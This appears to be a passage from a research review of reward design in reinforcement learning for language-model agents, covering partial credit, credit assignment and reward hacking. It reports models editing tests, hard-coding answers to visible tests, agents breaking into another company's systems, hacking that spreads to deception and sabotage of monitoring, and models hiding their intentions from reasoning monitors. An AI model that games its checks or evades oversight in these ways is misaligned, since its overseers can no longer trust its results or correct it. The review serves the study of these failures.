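Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 until the 30th command deletes the file, then predicts 0.1, and the attempt ends with a reward of 0.1. The deletion gets −0.4 and the later commands get 0, but the 29 useful commands before the deletion also get −0.4. So even an accurate critic prevents wrong blame only for the commands after a mistake. Credit for the earlier commands still depends on averaging over many attempts.

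The table shows the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks and the average score on a third, which gives partial credit.

| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.8% | 20.0% | 18.9 |
| Solved-or-not reward, from the starting model | 47.2% | not reported | 20.3 |
| Imitation only | 49.4% | 28.3% | 23.6 |
| Imitation, then counted checks (T1) | 64.0% | 38.0% | 27.9 |

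The two runs differed in more than their rewards. The solved-or-not run also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of the reward.

The 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers tested the model on the same 89 tasks every ten training steps, and the highest score was 64.0%. Between steps 20 and 60, the score stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%. They describe a limit of 60 turns per attempt for all models, yet T1 averaged 94.4 turns in one evaluation. In two published examples, T1 could use 500 turns, compared with 100 for the model before reinforcement learning. Looser limits could explain part of the gain.

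Partial credit was meant to help with tasks the model could not yet solve, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the gain was much larger on medium tasks than on hard ones. After imitation training, the share solved rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks and only from 30% to 33% on hard tasks, although the separate Terminal-Bench Hard shows a larger gain. On six unsolved tasks that the researchers examined, T1 ran out of time after 164 to 473 turns.

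### Graded and pass-or-fail scores on the same attempts

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, ran the controlled comparison that T1 lacks, but on a different kind of task. Their agent handles requests to an online shop by looking up customers and orders and changing a database. For each of five runs, they collected one batch of attempts, scored it in several ways and trained a separate copy of the model on each set of scores.

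Training on a graded score, based on how much of the database ended up correct, produced 5.2 percentage points more full successes than training on a pass-or-fail score. On a measure that also counts partial success, the untrained model scored 0.522, the model trained on pass-or-fail scores 0.484 and the model trained on graded scores 0.563. A score with three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, kept 96% of the advantage. This suggests that when every attempt in a group fails, the scores need to differ but need little precision. Each copy of the model received only one update, so the experiment cannot reveal problems that build up over a long training run.

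In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used partial credit throughout a full training run. Their reward is the fraction of requested checks that pass, but it drops to 0 if the agent breaks anything that worked before. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks earns 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0. This prevents the model from gaining reward by breaking old features to add new ones.

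After training on 1,700 tasks, their model solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 67.4%. On a benchmark of projects that take hours, it solved five of 20, up from one. Many of the starting model's failures were close to success. On one benchmark of new software features, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. In one case the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 checks. The researchers did not train a matching model with a pass-or-fail reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit.

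Their result does show that a group-based method can work with partial credit on such tasks. When Yang and colleagues tried GRPO with counted checks, the model scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, and they switched to the critic. They partly blame groups in which every attempt fails, but with counted checks such a group still produces an update if its attempts pass different numbers of checks. More convincingly, they also argue that repeating each task leaves room for fewer different tasks in a batch.

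### Tracing a result back to actions

Counting checks shows how much of a task an attempt completed, but not which commands completed it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, look for that information in the checker. Their method works in four steps:

1. It divides the final check into parts. For an online purchase, these might be the right product, the right size and a price within budget.
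2. It uses the record of the attempt to link each part to the actions that changed it, revealed the evidence for it or made it final.
3. It calculates how the final score would change if certain parts had turned out differently, which identifies the parts that mattered.
4. It adds a limited correction to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the linked actions. Where it finds no reliable link, it leaves the advantage unchanged.

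In one household task, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the countertop. If it finds the egg but puts it in the wrong place, GRPO penalises every action. VICT gives a positive correction for taking the egg and a negative one for the wrong placement.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), and separated the effects of partial credit from those of tracing.

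| Training | Household tasks solved | Purchases fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Corrections linked to random actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Partial credit for each part | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Partial credit alone produced a little over two-thirds of the gain on both benchmarks, and tracing added the rest. Random links removed nearly all of it, so the corrections have to reach the right actions.

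Zhou and colleagues found the opposite when they moved all of an attempt's credit to the turns where the database improved. The model did worse than when every turn shared the credit equally, and moving the credit to random turns was no more harmful. In 98% of attempts, the only visible progress came from the final change to the database, but success took a chain of five to eight tool calls. For example, an agent must look up an order before exchanging it, but the lookup doesn't change the database, so it received no credit.

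The two findings are compatible because VICT keeps the shared credit and only adds to it. It can also credit actions that reveal information, such as opening a product page. The experiments also differ in length, with 300 updates for VICT and one for Zhou and colleagues.

VICT's tasks were much shorter than T1's, with at most 50 actions in the household and 15 in the shop. VICT also requires someone to write the code that exposes the parts of each checker, which took 6.5 to 11.5 hours per benchmark. Li and colleagues note that the method is less suited to tasks where the main difficulty is finding any successful route.

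### Letting a model score progress

When the checker has no useful parts, another language model can judge how well an attempt is going. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate an attempt on a 20-point scale. They then average all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 14 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%, the score is 14.4. The average shows small differences between attempts that would tie if only the most likely rating were used.

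They tested these scores as an extra reward in two settings. With the scores, a simulated robot arm learning a task with a ketchup bottle needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach the same success rates as with the final result alone, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. When Qwen3-8B learned to solve mathematics problems with GRPO, it needed only about 1.1 times fewer training steps, or about 10%.

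The robot received scores for separate moments of an attempt, which helps with credit assignment. The mathematics model received one extra score for its whole solution, so every token still shared the same advantage, and that score had a weight of only 0.1. Qwen3-8B may also have already solved enough problems for most groups to contain both successes and failures. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and Kwok and colleagues leave training on long agent tasks to future work.

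Their measurements on terminal tasks suggest a difficulty for that work. The rank correlation between the order of an agent's steps and the progress score after each step was 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones, so scores tend to rise even when the agent is heading for failure. The correlation doesn't measure how far scores rise, so failed attempts may still end with lower scores. But a reward for rising scores would also go to many failed attempts.

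### When partial credit rewards stopping short

Finer scores give a learner more information per attempt, but they can change which policy is best. Take a task with 20 checks. A policy that always passes 19 earns an average of 0.95 under T1's reward. One that passes all 20 in 90% of attempts and none in the rest earns 0.90. The first policy scores higher even though it never solves the task, and it would earn 0 under a reward given only for solving it.

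The training method can strengthen or weaken the incentive to finish. If seven attempts in a GRPO group pass 19 checks and one passes all 20, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the complete attempt an advantage of about +2.65, the same as with a pass-or-fail reward. T1's method does not rescale rewards this way, so the last check adds only 0.05.

Badly chosen partial rewards have clearly done harm on other tasks. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports an ALFWorld experiment in which a simple rule gave credit to any action that had an effect. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects more often, which earned credit without advancing the task. It ended up close to the untrained model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (2026) reports a similar failure in packing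 items into as few containers as possible. Adding a bonus for tight packing at each step cut the number of optimal solutions from 729 to 342.

One safeguard is to make any complete solution worth more than any incomplete one. *Bench2Robust* (2026) gives unfinished tasks a reward below 0.3 and finished ones at least 0.3, before a penalty for repetition. Without the partial credit, 38% of its training tasks produced no difference in reward between attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, recommends pass-or-fail rewards when a model already succeeds sometimes. It recommends graded rewards only for models that never succeed or for tasks where a program can measure the distance to the goal, provided someone guards against exploitation.

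Li and colleagues tested the trade-off most directly. Partial credit raised the share of fully correct purchases by 12 percentage points over 300 updates, so it did not lead the model to stop at incomplete ones. Zhou and colleagues also measured full success, but after a single update. In robot control, Kwok and colleagues added progress scores only to successful attempts by default. This avoids rewarding failed attempts but leaves the effect of rewarding them untested.

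On long terminal tasks, T1 and the model that Mehta and colleagues trained both solved more tasks completely, so partial credit did not prevent full solutions. Neither study compared partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward on the same tasks. An earlier version of T1's reward capped the score for unsolved tasks at 0.4, but the researchers published no results comparing that version with the uncapped count.

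## When passing the check is not doing the task

A program's tests usually check only part of what the program should do. An attempt that passes the check without doing the task is a *false pass*, and it gets the same reward as a real solution.

Suppose a model solves a hard task in one attempt in 1,000,000 and produces a false pass in one attempt in 10,000. Ten million attempts then contain about 10 solutions and 1,000 false passes, so about 99% of the rewarded attempts are false. Training reinforces both kinds. If it made every rewarded answer more likely by the same factor, the pass rate could climb from 0.01% to nearly 100% while the model solved the task in only 1% of attempts. That would be 10,000 times as often as before, but someone looking only at the reward curve would think the model had mastered the task.

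Plain policy gradient training can make the imbalance worse. A language model computes each answer's probability from a number called a logit. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model of training. In its simplest case, where answers have no features in common, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · [ r(y) − average reward ]

If one false pass and one real solution both earn a reward of 1, but the false pass starts out 100 times as likely, its logit rises 100 times as fast and its lead grows.

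The same flaw does little damage on a task the model often solves. The table shows what share of rewarded attempts are false passes for two checkers, one of which lets through 100 times as many as the other.

| Real solutions | False passes: 1 in 10,000 | False passes: 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 50% |

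Larger tasks tend to be further down this table, because a real solution has to meet every requirement, while a false pass only has to meet the ones the checker tests. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, the checker tests 13 of them, and an attempt independently meets each one half the time. About one attempt in a million meets all 20, but one in 8,192 meets the 13 that are tested, so only one pass in 128 is a real solution. Doubling the task to 40 requirements, 26 of them tested, reduces that to one pass in 16,384.

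Having more possible actions doesn't by itself make it possible to pass the check without doing the task. A silent lock with 20 dials has far more codes than one with 10, but neither opens for a wrong code.

### How often models exploit their tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what models do when no real solution can pass the tests. They took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which contains real bugs from large software projects, and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one puzzle, the correct count is 2 but the changed test expects 3. A program can pass only by violating the description, so a pass never means that the model did the task. The instructions told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and each model could submit up to ten times.

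GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Models would probably cheat less often on tasks they can solve, because a correct solution would also pass.

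Newer models also exploit tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of the model's abilities.

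In an earlier report, METR (2026) found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects other measurements. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a public coding benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions with users for false claims of success and for attempts to weaken monitoring or review, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

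Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, got a very different result for Claude Opus 4.8. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from large software projects, after removing the known solutions and blocking internet access. Nearly every model still tried to find an answer, some much more often than others. Claude Opus 4.8 made a possible attempt on only one task, and Gui considers what it did there ordinary engineering work. Cursor's reviewer looked for successes that used an available solution, while Gui looked for attempts to find one that wasn't there, so a model's rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

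Gui also found that attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest tasks. No model tried to cheat on two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to the description of an image format. But Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between attempts, so a task that a model always fails would not count as hard. The finding is therefore evidence about tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which are also the tasks it learns most from under GRPO.

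In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Harder tasks and longer programs

The false-pass calculation predicts that hacks will make up a larger share of successes as honest solutions become rarer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested a similar prediction on thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, with tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or reading the answer from a file meant for the grader.

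Thaman then made the tasks harder with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution rose from 12 tool calls to 23. The average exploit rate across the 13 models doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
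| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for every model, though the increase for a model that started near zero could be chance. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero then learned mainly from outcome rewards and V3 mainly from examples. Reinforcement learning is therefore a likely cause of the gap between them, though this isn't proven because the rest of their later training also differed.

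Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven, in which later tasks needed the results of earlier ones. Exploits became much more common in chains of five. Thaman attributes this to the fifth task being the first whose result the model can't check for itself. However, the data are limited, because each model was tested on only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

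In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the program instead. Their 30 tasks range from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the description requires. For example, a database program might handle joining, grouping and filtering correctly in separate tests but fail on a query that uses all three. The researchers measured the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests.

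Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program. But the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways features can interact, which grows faster than the number of features. For example, going from 10 features to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

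In one extreme case, the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Instead, it wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table for its higher visible score.

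Deliberate exploits like this were rare. In most cases, the agent had built separate features that didn't work together, which is closer to unfinished work than to cheating. The distinction hardly matters for a learner, because either would earn reward on the visible tests.

*SpecBench* comes closest to measuring how hacking varies with the number of options, since a longer program is chosen from far more possible programs. But longer programs are also harder to write, and length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Thaman's harder versions changed the amount of honest work but not the shortcuts. The two *ImpossibleBench* task sets differ in the tools available as well as in the amount of code. None of these studies isolates the effect of having more options, which would require adding options while keeping the task, its difficulty and the checker the same.

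These studies' results also differ on whether stronger models hack more. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* but generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one in *ImpossibleBench*.

### A reward for failing fast

Sometimes the easiest way to earn a better score is to fail. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a model to write scripts that train other models. They wanted good results quickly, so they charged each script for its running time:

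relative reward = r − ρ·δ

Here r is the script's performance score, δ is its running time, and ρ is an estimate of the reward per second that good scripts earn.

Suppose ρ is 0.008 per second. A script that scores 0.7 after 100 seconds gets a relative reward of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. A script with an error in its first line scores 0 but stops after a hundredth of a second, so its relative reward is almost 0, which is higher than the working script's.

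Tian and Yang slightly overstate the case when they write that a script that fails immediately would beat all honest attempts, because a script that earns more than ρ per second gets a positive relative reward. But if ρ is the best rate that any policy can achieve, no honest policy averages more than 0, and immediate failure is at least as good as anything else. It is also very easy to find, since almost any string of characters is a program that crashes at once.

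The researchers removed this incentive by treating every failed script as if it had used the full time limit and subtracting another 10 points. They describe this change as a precaution, so the example shows what the formula would have rewarded rather than behavior the agent learned.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to exploit tests may also behave worse elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack on the kind of coding tasks it uses in production training. According to Rogero, these models became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped the misbehaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

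In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used GRPO to train it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and described possible hacks in the prompt. By the end of training, in the runs where the model learned to hack, it did so in almost every attempt.

The researchers then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour. Eight used situations that a second model invented to provoke misbehaviour, and two used fixed scenarios. In one scenario, the model assists at a trading firm and could get its role expanded by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, which suggests that the hacking caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

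The prompt described the hacks, so the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided. The scenarios are also artificial, and another language model judged the results. But the study suggests that hacking a test can affect more than the score on that test.

### When a wrong reward does no harm

Some errors in a reward have little effect on what a model learns, and a few help. Shang and colleagues sort errors by how they affect progress on the true reward. An error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the model's average reward at the start of training. For example, if a model averages 0.4 and the checker gives a useless answer 0.1 instead of 0, training will normally still make that answer less likely.

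A checker's error can help if it keeps a model from converging on a mediocre answer. Suppose the model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 30%, the best answer, worth 1, with probability 1%, and worthless answers otherwise. Its average reward is 0.16. Under the logit formula, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about a twelfth as fast. If the checker wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, that answer's logit falls while the best answer's rises. Conversely, Shang and colleagues also show that partial credit can slow learning when the starting model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

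Shang and colleagues also prove that an error has little effect if the starting model is very unlikely to give the wrongly scored answer. But the probability at which this guarantee holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a false pass with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could be harmless in a short run but not in a long one. The real solution in that example is even rarer, so a perfect checker wouldn't produce quick progress either.

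The proof also assumes that each update uses the exact average over all answers. GRPO instead samples a few attempts and rescales their rewards, so a lone false pass among failures gets a large advantage, however unlikely it was.

An exact checker rules out many false passes. Lean, for example, accepts no invalid proof steps, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended. Exactness is less useful when the measured result leaves out something that matters. A checker that scores a negotiation only by its final price can read that price correctly and still reward lying.

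### What reduces hacking

Making environments stricter is among the best-supported ways to reduce exploits. Thaman protected the files used for grading, limited what the agents could read, verified each step and varied intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the rate of completed tasks barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But a similar reduction would not be enough on the hardest tasks. If false passes became eight times rarer in the opening example, they would still make up about 93% of the rewarded attempts.

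Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to almost zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored that performance. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop models from writing code that recognises particular tests. In *SpecBench*, the hidden tests exposed the fake compiler immediately. A table of answers works only while the tests stay the same, so varying them should also help.

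When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They conclude that extra tests help when the agent can do the work but lacks a signal to do it, and can widen the gap when combining the features is itself hard.

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but not reliably. On one set of *ImpossibleBench* puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites, a model hacked in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference.

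Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by reporting that it was faulty. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Like the strict prompt, the option gives the model a legitimate alternative when honest work can't pass. An ordinary outcome reward would undermine the option during training, because a justified refusal would earn 0, the same as a failure. The same problem arose in price bargaining.

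Penalties work well when a program can recognise the bad result with certainty, such as a crashed script. Hacks are harder to recognise. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. Rogero reports that monitoring and penalising hacks during training reduces but does not eliminate them. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also teach it to hide its intentions while still hacking.

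*Inoculation prompting* leaves the hacking in place but is meant to change what the model learns from it. During training, the prompt says that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so the model learns hacking as an instructed behaviour instead of a forbidden one. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still hacked, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to hack. Anthropic's study had found a similar benefit, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

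Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept that view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its average misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will affect it.

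Tests after training can also miss problems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so it appears only in particular contexts. A model that behaves well in a standard evaluation may therefore have learned to pass that check too.
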